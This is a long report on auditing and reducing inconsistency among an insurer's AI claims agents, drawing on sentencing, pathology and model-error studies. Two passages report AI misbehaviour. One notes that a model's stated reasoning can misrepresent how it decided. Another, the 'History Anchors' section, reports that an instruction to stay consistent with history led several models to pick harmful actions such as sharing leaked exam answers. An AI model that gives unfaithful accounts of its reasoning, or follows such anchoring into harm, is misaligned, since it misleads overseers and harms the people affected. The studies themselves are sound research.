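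Five runs per agent and claim is a reasonable starting point. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, running each configuration five times per task. Even among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A single run therefore had a reliability of 0.46, and averaging five runs raises this to 0.81. Claims agents do shorter jobs and may vary less from run to run, in which case fewer runs would be enough.

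Some runs will produce no answer. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their combinations of task and configuration, the agent finished on some runs but not on others. The insurer should report unfinished runs separately, because leaving them out would make an unreliable agent look better.

The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. Khatchadourian distinguishes the share of runs that match a reference run from the share of cases on which every run matches. If an agent gives its usual decision on 95% of runs, all five runs will match on about 77% of claims, but all ten will match on only about 60%. An insurer that uses the stricter measure has to keep the number of runs fixed, or agents will seem to become less consistent when auditors run them more times.

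Running 40 agents five times on each of 300 claims produces 60,000 recommendations, which would cost $6,000 at an assumed ten cents each. Messing's 50,760 safety judgments cost about $12, but those texts were far shorter than a claim file with photographs. A pilot can be much smaller. To find the largest source of variance, Messing recommends at least 30 items, two versions of the prompt and three repeats, or 180 calls. Getting a usable estimate of each source's size takes at least three versions of the prompt and five repeats.

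Camuffo and colleagues recommend separate budgets for prompts, repeated runs and models. Setting these budgets in advance stops researchers from trying new prompts until they get the result they want. The insurer has only one base model, so it has to set the numbers of agents, claims and runs in advance.

### Reporting by type of claim

The auditors can then separate level, pattern and occasion noise with the unbiased method used earlier for agents A, B and C. They should do this for each type of claim, because consistency can vary greatly between tasks. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, the share of configurations that finished on some runs but not others was 18% for astronomy questions and 72% for predicting how RNA folds.

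Suppose the insurer gets these results:

| Type of claim | Share of live claims | Noise index | Chance that a second agent reverses the decision | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sum benefits | 40% | 1% | 0.1% | $300 |
| Windows and doors | 30% | 6% | 0.4% | $600 |
| Water damage | 20% | 22% | 2% | $4,100 |
| Storm damage | 10% | 25% | 4% | $9,800 |

Weighted by the share of live claims, the noise index is 9.1% and the reversal rate is 0.96%, so the insurer meets the limits on both overall. But water and storm claims break all three limits, and they make up nearly a third of the business. Some of the storm gap may come from handler 22's local prices, so the auditors should compare the payments with final invoices before calling it noise.

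### Finding the cause

These results don't show why handler 12's agent pays less than others for floors. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence because, as Khatchadourian notes, OpenAI has found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Changing one component and rerunning the same claims is more informative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this for coding agents, along with comparing the results item by item, which makes small changes easier to detect.

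For the swaps, the insurer needs a common template, meaning an agent with company-approved instructions, files, tools and thresholds. Suppose the template recommends $8,500 for the oak floor and handler 12's agent recommends $7,800. The auditors try each combination of the two agents' instructions and price lists:

| | Template's files | Handler 12's price list |
|---|---|---|
| Template's instructions | $8,500 | $8,500 |
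| Handler 12's instructions | $8,300 | $7,800 |

Handler 12's instructions alone lower the payment by $200, because the agent reprices the job from the base model's general knowledge. The price list alone changes nothing, because the template's instructions don't tell the agent to use it. Together they lower the payment by $700. An auditor who added one component at a time to the template would explain only $200 of the $700. An auditor who removed one component at a time from handler 12's agent would find changes of $500 and $700, which add up to $1,200. The $500 discrepancy in both cases is an interaction, an effect that appears only when the two components are together.

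Wiedmann and colleagues found interactions that reversed an effect. In their main experiment, giving the agent more time raised the average score of the largest model but lowered the scores of the two smaller ones.

Testing every combination of four components takes 16 versions of the agent. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a design that needs only eight. The insurer can copy it by testing the versions that contain none, two or all four of handler 12's components. This design separates each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, but it can't distinguish some of those interactions from each other, such as one between instructions and files from one between tools and thresholds. If the auditors find an effect that could come from either pair, they can test all four combinations of the pair they suspect, as in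 the table.

A small test may show that several components matter without showing which matters most. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components from a research agent, one at a time, and compared the results on 30 combinations of model and task. Every removal lowered the score, but the test could not reliably rank the four effects.

Thresholds need extra care because the same number can be in two places. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) describes putting a corrupted table of thresholds into an agent's memory file to see which source the agent used. The agent relied on one source more than the other, and raising its reasoning effort changed which one it chose. If handler 31's $10,000 limit is in both the settings and an uploaded memo, changing it in only one place may have no effect. The auditors should also try quotes of $9,900 and $10,100, because the limit will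 affect decisions as a jump between those amounts.

Auditors will naturally run these tests on the claims where handler 12's agent differed most from the others. Some of those differences arose by chance and will shrink when the test is repeated, whatever the auditors change, so auditors should rerun the original agent alongside the altered versions.

Reference files and factual instructions are probably the best place to start an audit. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment, the information the agent received had the largest effect on all three tasks where the comparison was possible. Prompting the agent to check its own answer had the smallest effect.

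### Three kinds of limit

A maximum noise index limits the typical difference between two agents, but it can still allow a rare large one. Suppose 39 agents pay the same amount on every claim and the fortieth pays double. The 39 pairs that include the fortieth agent each have a gap of 67%, and the other 741 pairs have none, so the index is only 3.3%. The insurer would easily meet its 10% limit even though one claimant in forty would be paid double.

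A maximum rate of reversed decisions is easier to explain to customers, but it doesn't measure differences in amount. If one agent pays $6,000 for a floor and another pays $9,000 for the same floor, neither decision counts as reversed. Khatchadourian proposes that a compliance agent should reach the same decision at least 95% of the time on alerts that need escalating. But agents can meet such limits and still be wrong, as Qwen2.5 7B was on most alerts, so the insurer also needs an accuracy requirement.

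Limiting the gap between the highest and lowest payments on any single claim protects the unluckiest customer, but the gap tends to grow with the number of agents tested. If payments on a claim follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, the gap will typically be about $1,700 among three agents, $3,100 among ten and $4,300 among forty. A team with three agents would usually meet a $3,000 limit, and a team with forty would almost always exceed it, even though payments vary equally in both teams. The limit should therefore specify the number of agents tested. One odd run can also push the gap over the limit, so the auditors should rerun the claim before attributing the gap to an agent.

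None of the three limits would catch an error that all forty agents share, such as underpaying every oak floor by $800.

Exceeding the limit must also have consequences. Jarmak distinguishes a review that records a rejection but lets the work continue from a gate that stops the work. If handler 7's agent is responsible for a breach on water claims, the routing software should stop sending it water claims until it passes a new test. An agent's distance from the middle payment is a useful first guide to whether it is responsible. But the agent furthest from the others may be the only one that is right, as agent B was in the coastal example, so the insurer should check the reference answer before it suspends an agent.

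### How much an audit can prove

Suppose the auditors pick 300 live claims at random, send each one to two randomly chosen agents and find no reversals. The true reversal rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no reversals in 300 independent claims is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of claims. Even a few reversals raise the bound considerably:

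| Reversals in 300 claims | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Before the audit, the insurer has to decide whether the observed rate or the upper bound must be below the limit. Using the observed rate makes a small test too easy to pass. If the true rate were 2%, twice the limit, a test on 50 claims would have a 36% chance of finding no reversals. Using the upper bound requires a larger test. After one reversal, the insurer would need about 475 claims in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

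The claims have to be independent. Running 30 claims ten times each also produces 300 results, but with only 30 different claims, finding no reversals would show only that the rate is below about 10%. Repeated runs of one agent can also leave much uncertainty. Khatchadourian calculates that eight identical decisions in eight runs are compatible with a true consistency from 63% to 100%.

Setting a separate limit for each type of claim also takes more data. If the insurer found no reversals in 75 storm claims, the upper bound on the reversal rate for storms would be 3.9%. To show a rate below 1% for each of its four types, the insurer would need about 300 claims of each.

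The calculation works for large gaps too. If none of 300 random claims has a gap above $3,000, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its claims have one, but no audit can show that such a gap will never occur.

Estimating how much the agents differ is a separate problem, which depends on the number of agents. Suppose the auditors estimate that level noise has a standard deviation of $2,000. If the agents' true averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence intervals are:

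| Agents tested | Interval as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for an estimate of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | $1,380 to $3,650 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 1.28 | $1,640 to $2,570 |

For *n* agents, each multiple is √((*n* − 1) / χ²), where χ² is the upper or lower 2.5% point of the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how much the variance of a random sample varies by chance. The intervals are accurate only if the auditors know each agent's average almost exactly, so a test with few claims would have wider ones. They apply to all the agents that handlers might build. An insurer that tests all forty of its agents knows how much those forty differ, apart from the uncertainty due to claims and runs, but it needs the interval to predict how much next year's agents will differ.

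Running each agent more times can't make up for testing too few agents. Suppose the variances are 4 for level noise, 9 for pattern noise and 1 for occasion noise, with payments in thousands of dollars. If each agent assesses 50 claims once, the variance of the agents' averages is 4 + 9/50 + 1/50 = 4.20. If each agent assesses every claim ten times, it is 4 + 9/50 + 1/500 = 4.18. Ten times as many runs remove almost none of the uncertainty, because every run of handler 7's agent applies the same five-year rule. To learn how widely handlers' rules vary, the auditors have to test more handlers' agents.

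Messing found a similar waste in a general-knowledge test, where asking each question three times used two-thirds of the budget for a negligible gain in precision. The usual confidence intervals were also too narrow when there were few prompts. With only three prompts, the 95% intervals contained the true value just 80% to 90% of the time. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new datasets from the estimated variances, corrected this with little extra computation.

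The auditors can draw 300 claims with replacement from the original 300, keeping the same number of each type, and recalculate the noise index. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval for these forty agents.

### Checking after the audit

Agents change after an audit because handlers edit them, their memories grow and providers update models. The simplest way to catch these changes is to have every agent judge the same set of perhaps thirty check claims each week, and again after every edit. Because the claims stay the same, a lasting change in the payments must come from the agent, its data or the base model. If all forty agents start paying more for floors in the same week, the model or a shared file has probably changed. The noise index wouldn't reveal a shift that all the agents share.

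Weekly checks on forty agents will also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the insurer should expect about two a week, so it should repeat a failed check before suspending an agent.

Handlers shouldn't know which claims are in the check set. Otherwise they can try several versions of an agent and keep whichever happens to score best. Messing simulated this on a five-point scale and found that choosing the best of ten configurations inflated the expected score by 0.26 points. The insurer should also replace some of the check claims regularly, because repeated edits can fit an agent to those claims even if nobody intends to cheat.

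Replaying live claims through other agents keeps the test up to date. Each week, the software could pick 25 new claims at random and send a copy of each file to a second agent, with the same data the first agent had. The second recommendation doesn't affect the payment. After twelve weeks, the insurer has 300 independent claims in the proportions it actually receives, so it can use the simple 1% calculation. It can't use the audit's 300 claims this way for the business as a whole, because they include too many storm claims.

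The insurer may also need to replay claims through the original agent, such as when a regulator asks it to reproduce past decisions. These replays measure only occasion noise, while replays through a second agent also include level and pattern noise. Khatchadourian points out that an examiner who picks several decisions expects all of them to reproduce. If the examiner picks 20 and each has a 98% chance of reproducing, the chance that all 20 will is 67%. Khatchadourian also suggests repeating the replays through the original agent after a restart, and treats a fall in consistency of less than 10 percentage points as acceptable.

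The insurer should repeat the full audit when the base model changes, because components that mattered little on the old model may matter a lot on the new one. When Wiedmann and colleagues replaced their open-weight models with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit went from the third most important setting to the most important, ahead of the information in the prompt. The insurer should run all forty agents on the same claims with both models before it switches, because the provider may later withdraw the old one. Comparing the two sets of payments will show whether the average payment has changed and whether the agents disagree more.

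## Which measures reduce inconsistency

Once an audit has shown that the insurer's agents disagree too much on water and storm claims, the insurer can combine several agents' answers, restrict what builders may change, or send difficult claims to a person. Courts and hospitals have tried similar measures to make human decisions more consistent, with mixed results.

### Judges who consult each other

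In a sentencing council, several judges review the same case and each propose a sentence. They then discuss the case with the sentencing judge, who still decides alone. Federal judges in Detroit, Brooklyn and Chicago held such councils in the 1960s.

Diamond and Zeisel's *Sentencing Councils* (1975) developed a measure of disparity and applied it to the courts in Chicago and Brooklyn. According to Hofer and colleagues, Diamond and Zeisel inferred that judges' different sentencing philosophies were a primary cause of the disparity. If so, a council has to address those differences as well as correct lapses of attention.

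In *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981), the Federal Judicial Center compared sentences before and after each of the three courts introduced its council. It used 6,937 cases from these courts, plus 1,583 from Philadelphia, which had no council, to check for general trends. The researchers looked at prison terms, probation terms and the share of offenders imprisoned, separately for crimes such as car theft and forgery. This table shows in how many of these categories disparity changed:

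| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The increases surprised the researchers. In Brooklyn, three judges got through many cases quickly while colleagues waited their turn, and nobody seemed to mind disagreement. Chicago's judges cared much more about reaching a consensus, and disparity in their sentence lengths didn't rise for any crime. The Federal Judicial Center suggests that the Brooklyn judges learned exactly how they differed but had no reason to resolve it. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and three courts are too few to test it.

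A sentencing council may also change a sentence without changing how its members judge cases on their own. In the 1974 experiment that Partridge and Eldridge ran for the Federal Judicial Center, ten judges from the Brooklyn court were used to consulting two colleagues. When they sentenced alone, their prison terms still ranged from 5 to 15 years for both the extortionate lender and the bank robber.

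The insurer's nearest equivalent would be a monthly meeting where handlers discuss the claims on which their agents differed most. The Brooklyn results suggest that each discussion should end with an agreed rule. Otherwise, handler 7 may keep the five-year deduction and only get better at defending it. Agents have an advantage over judges here, because a rule put into every agent stays there until somebody edits it.

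### Second opinions

A hospital can ask a second pathologist to read every biopsy. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* measured how much this would improve the diagnosis of moles and melanomas. Single readings differed from an expert panel's diagnosis 47.9% of the time, and second opinions reduced this only to 44.8%.

The small improvement came entirely from a drop in readings that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%. The share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. Pathologists seem to have made this mistake on the same moles. For moles with moderately abnormal cells, 75.3% of single readings were wrong, so a second reader would often repeat the first reader's error.

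A vote can even make such errors more common. Suppose three pathologists read a slide independently and the majority decides. If each has a 25% chance of misreading it, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, but if each has a 75% chance, it will be wrong about 84% of the time.

Second opinions worked much better in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR*, a test in which 41 Chinese centres scored breast cancer samples for three proteins. Agreement with the reference scores rose from 80.9% for single readings to 90.9% with a second opinion, and up to 31 of the centres benefited. On one sample, the number of centres that were wrong fell from 34 to 19 after a second opinion. A vote among equally skilled, independent readers wouldn't produce that improvement, so the second readers may have been more expert or may have noticed different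 things.

For the insurer, the lesson is that a second agent is useful only if it gets different claims wrong.

### Averaging agents that share errors

The insurer could run several agents on each claim and pay the average of their recommendations. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors, meaning its recommended payments minus the right ones. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors and *n* the number of agents. The variance of the sum of their errors contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

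variance of the mean = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Suppose σ is 3 (in thousands of dollars), ρ is 0.5 and the insurer averages the outputs of four agents. The variance is 9 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 5.625, so the standard deviation is 2.37. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.5. Adding more agents reduces only the second term in the brackets, so the standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 2.12 here.

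| Agents averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.22 | 2.48 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 2.15 | 2.43 |

The last column uses a measured correlation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared their ratings with those of 20 models. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two such models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. The true correlation may be lower than 0.65, because any mistake in a human rating would appear as an error in every model's rating of that résumé.

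Kim and colleagues found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions, which have clearer answers. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading the base model may reduce the benefit of averaging even as it improves each agent.

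All these correlations are between different models. Agents built on one base model share its gaps in knowledge, so their errors could easily be more correlated than this. Their builders' different rules and files would lower the correlation. The insurer can measure it directly by calculating every agent's error on claims with reference payments, then correlating the errors for each pair of agents.

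Averaging reduces disagreement more than it reduces error. In the example with ρ = 0.5, half of the error variance of 9 is common to all the agents and the other half is individual. If the insurer averages four agents drawn at random for each claim, the individual variance falls from 4.5 to about 1.1. Inconsistency, measured as the standard deviation of the individual part, therefore halves from 2.12 to 1.06. A noise audit would show this improvement, but not that the standard deviation of the total error falls by only a fifth, from 3 to 2.37.

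Yes-or-no decisions and multiple-choice answers are combined by voting instead of averaging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the best model, which can only be identified after scoring all of them. Still, an insurer that knows which of its agents is most accurate may do better to use that agent alone.

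### Sending disagreements to a person

The majority of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the Colombian questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. On the other 14.1%, at least one model disagreed with the majority and was right, so the vote discarded useful information. Sending every disagreement to a lawyer would therefore have flagged at least about 90% of the majority's mistakes. It would also have flagged many questions that the majority got right, since one disagreeing model would be enough to flag a question.

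The insurer could run a second agent on every fraud decision and ask a senior adjuster to decide whenever the two disagree. Suppose each agent is wrong on a share *p* of claims. The chance that both are wrong is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 10%, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to the adjuster | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions left, if the adjuster is always right | 1% | 5.5% |

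When a decision has only two possible answers, two agents that are both wrong must agree, so nobody reviews the claim. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second agent removes fewer than half of the wrong decisions. The adjuster's queue is also half as long as it would be with independent errors, and a manager could easily take the shorter queue as a sign that the agents are doing well.

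For payments, the insurer needs a threshold, such as sending a claim to an adjuster if two recommendations differ by more than 10%. Adjusters also disagree with each other, so letting whichever one is free settle each case could bring back much of the inconsistency. A small group of adjusters who have agreed on what the policy's difficult terms mean would be safer.

The insurer shouldn't treat agreement with a strong agent as proof of accuracy. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake.

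Shared judgments also weaken appeals. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 employers. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject, so the 20% doesn't measure error. But when a homeowner appeals one agent's decision to another agent on the same base model, the second decision isn't fully independent of the first.

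### Formulas and scoring forms

A simple formula is a stronger measure than averaging or review because it replaces case-by-case judgment. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues report that, in several hundred comparisons over 60 years, formulas and other algorithms were more accurate than people in about half and roughly tied with them in the rest. One reason is that a formula always gives the same output for the same input.

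Companies often assume that they need thousands of past outcomes to build a formula. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule", which needs none:

1. Choose about six to eight facts that clearly bear on the outcome.
2. Put them on a common scale, for example by measuring how many standard deviations each one is from its average.
3. Add them up with equal weights, using a plus or minus sign according to the obvious direction.

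For fraud referrals, the insurer might include the number of earlier claims, the number of missing receipts and the age of the policy in the score. Suppose a claim is 1.5 standard deviations above average on earlier claims, 0.5 above on missing receipts and 1 below on policy age. A newer policy is more suspicious, so these three facts add 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 points. The insurer could then refer the 5% of claims with the highest scores.

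Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues say that reasoned rules, which use equal weights, are about as accurate as fitted statistical models in many contexts. They acknowledge that formulas work badly when facts are hard to code or when the decision depends on negotiation, and they want managers to be able to override a formula in clear-cut cases. The contests compared formulas with people, so they don't show that a reasoned rule would be better than a good language model at reading a claim file.

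A fixed scoring form is a compromise in which each agent reads the file and fills in the same items, and ordinary software calculates the payment. For the oak floor, the items could be the damaged area, the price per square metre and the deduction for wear. Agents can still disagree about these items, but no longer about how to combine them. If their area estimates have a standard deviation of 5%, their price estimates have one of 8%, and the two are unrelated, payments will have a standard deviation of about √(5² + 8²) = 9.4%. The insurer can see from the completed forms that differences in price cause more of the inconsistency.

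Using one form removes differences caused by the format of the answer, but results from human raters also suggest that a form has limits. The 41 Chinese centres scored their samples, yet their first readings differed from the reference about a fifth of the time. The radiologists in Howard's study shared definitions but applied them differently.

### A locked rule with open fields

Instead of scoring each item, the insurer could write one set of decision instructions, lock it in every agent, and let builders fill in a few fields. All the agents would then apply the same deduction for wear, but handler 22 could still choose an approved coastal price list.

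Locking matters because people often ignore optional rules. The National Academies' *Sentencing Reforms and Their Effects* describes Denver's voluntary guidelines, which matched judges' decisions on whether to imprison in about 70% of cases both before and after they were introduced. In Minnesota, where judges needed compelling reasons to depart from the guidelines, the share of offenders imprisoned when the guidelines called for it rose from 44% to 77%. An insurer that only emails handlers a standard paragraph should expect a result closer to Denver's.

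A strict rule can push discretion into another part of the process. New York introduced severe mandatory sentences for drug crimes in 1973. The National Academies report that the chance of imprisonment after conviction rose from 34% in 1972 to 55% in 1976. Yet a person arrested for a drug crime was no more likely to go to prison than before, because indictments and convictions became less common. Similarly, a handler who can't change the deduction for wear might change how the agent estimates the age of a floor. The insurer should log the inputs to the locked rule as well as the payments.

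Open fields need limits because their effects multiply. Suppose builders may set a labour factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that multiplies the whole payment. For a $9,000 floor, payments can range from $8,100 to $9,900, a gap of $1,800. If builders also get a second factor with the same range, payments can range from $7,290 to $10,890. This $3,600 gap is over the insurer's $3,000 limit, although each field allows only a 10% adjustment.

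If a locked rule is wrong, it also repeats the same mistake for every claimant, just as standardising on agent C made payments less accurate in the earlier example. The insurer should test the rule on claims with reference payments before locking it. Locking doesn't remove occasion noise, because the model can still interpret the same rule differently on different runs.

### Worked cases and instructions to stay consistent

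The insurer could also give every agent the same solved claims as examples, instead of the ones handlers have uploaded. Yao and colleagues' refund experiment showed that past cases can change decisions, so a common set should remove one source of disagreement. But even correctly decided cases made two of the models in that experiment agree less with human reviewers, so a shared set could lead all forty agents to make the same errors. The insurer should test for this by running the agents with and without the examples on claims that have reference answers, leaving out any claim that resembles an example.

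It may seem natural to add an instruction to stay consistent with earlier decisions. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested such an instruction on 17 models in 100 short scenarios. In one of them, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam questions, paid for them, and used them to plan revision. The model then chooses what the student does next from two harmless options, such as telling the instructor, and two harmful ones, such as sharing the answers. Each model saw the scenarios with and without a sentence telling it to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. These are the shares of scenarios in which four of the models chose a harmful option:

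| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The instruction did little harm when all three earlier actions were safe, with no model choosing a harmful option more than 8% of the time. With the instruction, one unsafe action out of three raised that rate to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below. With two unsafe actions, GPT-5.5 reached 76%.

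The test was severe because the sentence said that the model "MUST" stay consistent, and Rodríguez Salgado turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. Newer models that can reason first may resist better. But the harmful options in these scenarios were obvious, whereas an $800 underpayment on a floor doesn't look like misconduct, so an agent may have even less reason to depart from it.

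Yao and colleagues found that the largest Claude and GPT models didn't tend to copy past decisions, but Rodríguez Salgado found that the consistency instruction affected larger models in these families more than the smallest ones. A builder who adds that instruction could therefore lose this advantage of a larger model. Agents should instead apply the written policy consistently, and the insurer should keep unreviewed settlements out of the memory that agents use for new settlements.

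### Choosing between the measures

The entries below follow mostly from how each measure works, because the effect sizes from courts and pathology don't transfer directly to claims agents.

| Measure | Noise it can reduce | Main cost | Freedom left to builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings of handlers | Level and pattern, if handlers agree on rules | Staff time | Everything the handlers haven't agreed on |
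| Averaging runs of one agent | Occasion | Extra runs | Full |
| Averaging several agents | All three kinds | Extra runs | Full, but each builder has less influence on the payment |
| Sending disagreements to a person | All three kinds, on the claims it catches | A second run and adjusters' time | Full |
| Shared worked cases | Level and pattern that come from different examples | Choosing and testing the cases | Instructions, tools and thresholds |
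| Fixed scoring form | Level and pattern that come from combining facts differently | Designing the form | How the agent finds and judges the facts |
| Locked rule with open fields | Most level and pattern | Writing and testing the rule | Only the open fields |
| Simple formula | All three kinds, except in the facts that go into it | Losing facts that are hard to code | Almost none |

Averaging is cheap compared with human review. At ten cents a run, averaging four agents on 10,000 claims would cost $3,000 more than using one. Checking the same claims with a second agent would add only $1,000 in runs, but if 9% of them went to an adjuster for half an hour each, the reviews would take 450 hours.

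## When consistency matters more than local fit

Locking a rule into every agent stops handler 7 from applying a private deduction for wear, but it can also stop handler 22 from using the prices coastal builders actually charge. Lawyers, doctors and economists have argued about this trade-off for decades, and whether it is worth making depends on the decision.

### The case for consistency

The most familiar argument for consistency is that like cases deserve like treatment. Hofer and colleagues write that few people would defend giving similar offenders different sentences solely because they drew different judges. *Noise*, as quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, makes the broader claim that unwanted variability causes "rampant injustice, high economic costs, and errors of many kinds".

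This argument is stronger for an insurer than for an employer choosing between strangers, because the employer hasn't promised the applicants anything. The homeowner with the ruined floor has paid premiums for a promise to cover the reasonable cost of repair, and every other holder of that policy bought the same promise.

Consistency also lets people plan. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, with standards, whose content a judge decides afterwards. "Deduct a third for floors more than five years old" is a rule, and "pay the reasonable cost" is a standard. People are more likely to act on a rule because they can easily find out what it means for them. A homeowner who knows about the deduction can buy cover that replaces old floors with new ones, but can't plan around a one-in-forty chance of getting handler 7.

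Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose the insurer would spend $50,000 on research to write a good rule about wear, and without it each claim takes an extra $20 of an adjuster's time. The rule recovers its cost after 2,500 claims. If an agent can interpret the vague clause for ten cents per claim, the rule saves much less money, and the insurer needs it mainly for predictability and equal treatment.

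A predictable rule is also easier to exploit. If every agent accepted quotes below $10,000, any contractor could inflate their small quotes, not only the few who have worked out handler 31's habits.

A third argument concerns arbitrary power. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge whose 1973 book *Criminal Sentences* helped start American sentencing reform, objected that judges had almost unchecked power over sentence length. A claims handler has far less power than a judge, but the claimant never sees handler 7's five-year rule. A published rule gives the claimant something to cite in an appeal.

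In medicine, consistent decisions can still give patients different treatments. In the early 1970s the doctor John Wennberg found that neighbouring areas of Vermont had very different rates of tonsil removal and other operations. He later called such variation unwarranted when patients' illnesses, their preferences and medical evidence don't explain it. Almost every eligible patient should get a treatment that clearly works, such as beta-blockers after a heart attack, so low rates are failures. Some women with early breast cancer prefer to have the lump removed and others the whole breast, so treatment should vary with the patient's preference, not the surgeon's. Wennberg also found that people with chronic illnesses spent more time in hospital in areas with more beds, though the number of beds has little to do with what patients need.

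### The case for discretion

Hofer and colleagues note that nobody, including the Sentencing Commission, claims that the federal sentencing guidelines list every relevant fact. Their example is an offender who looks after young children. Many people would want to keep that offender out of prison, but childcare isn't clearly related to the legal purposes of sentencing, and leniency might seem unfair to a childless person guilty of the same crime.

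A rule can also apply to the wrong cases. The five-year deduction applies to an eleven-year-old floor that the owner resealed last year, but not to a four-year-old floor that three dogs had already wrecked.

Treating everyone the same way can also disadvantage those who need more help, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. For example, a 30-day deadline for sending receipts is much harder for someone in hospital to meet.

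Strict rules may also waste good judgment. Kling notes that *Noise* recommends choosing open-minded people to make decisions and then giving them tighter rules. Such people might not want the job, or might stop using the judgment they were chosen for. Kling offers no data on this, but handler 22, for example, might stop collecting invoices if the agent can't use them. Kling also suggests preventing defects early in the process, as factories do in quality control. An insurer that required a measured floor plan and clear photographs with every claim might reduce disagreement without restricting anyone.

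Rules can also move discretion instead of removing it, as New York's drug laws seem to have done. Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, argued in their 1998 book *Fear of Judging* that the federal sentencing guidelines had shifted power from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges and negotiate guilty pleas. Hofer and colleagues accept that plea agreements that ignore the guidelines could bring disparity back. Comparing judges doesn't directly measure this effect, so their finding that judges became somewhat more alike doesn't prove that defendants were treated more equally. At the insurer, discretion could shift in the same way to whoever describes the damage.

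The last argument is that an organisation learns from variation. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) review objections to making all decisions of one type with a single algorithm and find this one perhaps the most compelling. They simulated 1,000 people who choose, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results and picks the option with the better record so far. If the option with the higher success rate does badly by chance early on, people stop choosing it and its record never recovers.

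In one version of the simulation, everybody saw all the earlier results, while in the other, separate groups saw only their own. The separate groups together identified the better option more often, and having more groups helped, because an unlucky start in one group didn't discourage the others. An insurer could wrongly reject an option after an unlucky start if it paid quotes in full for a month, got three inflated ones and permanently banned the practice.

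A single system could still experiment on purpose. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen in a market, because few people want to buy a probably inferior car so that later buyers can learn from it. But the insurer benefits from its own experiments. It can apply handler 31's practice to a random 5% of claims and compare the total cost, including disputes, with the rest. The insurer would learn more from this than from forty handlers who each change several things at once on different claims, so the learning argument is a better reason to run planned trials than to leave the agents alone.

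### How much weight local judgment deserves

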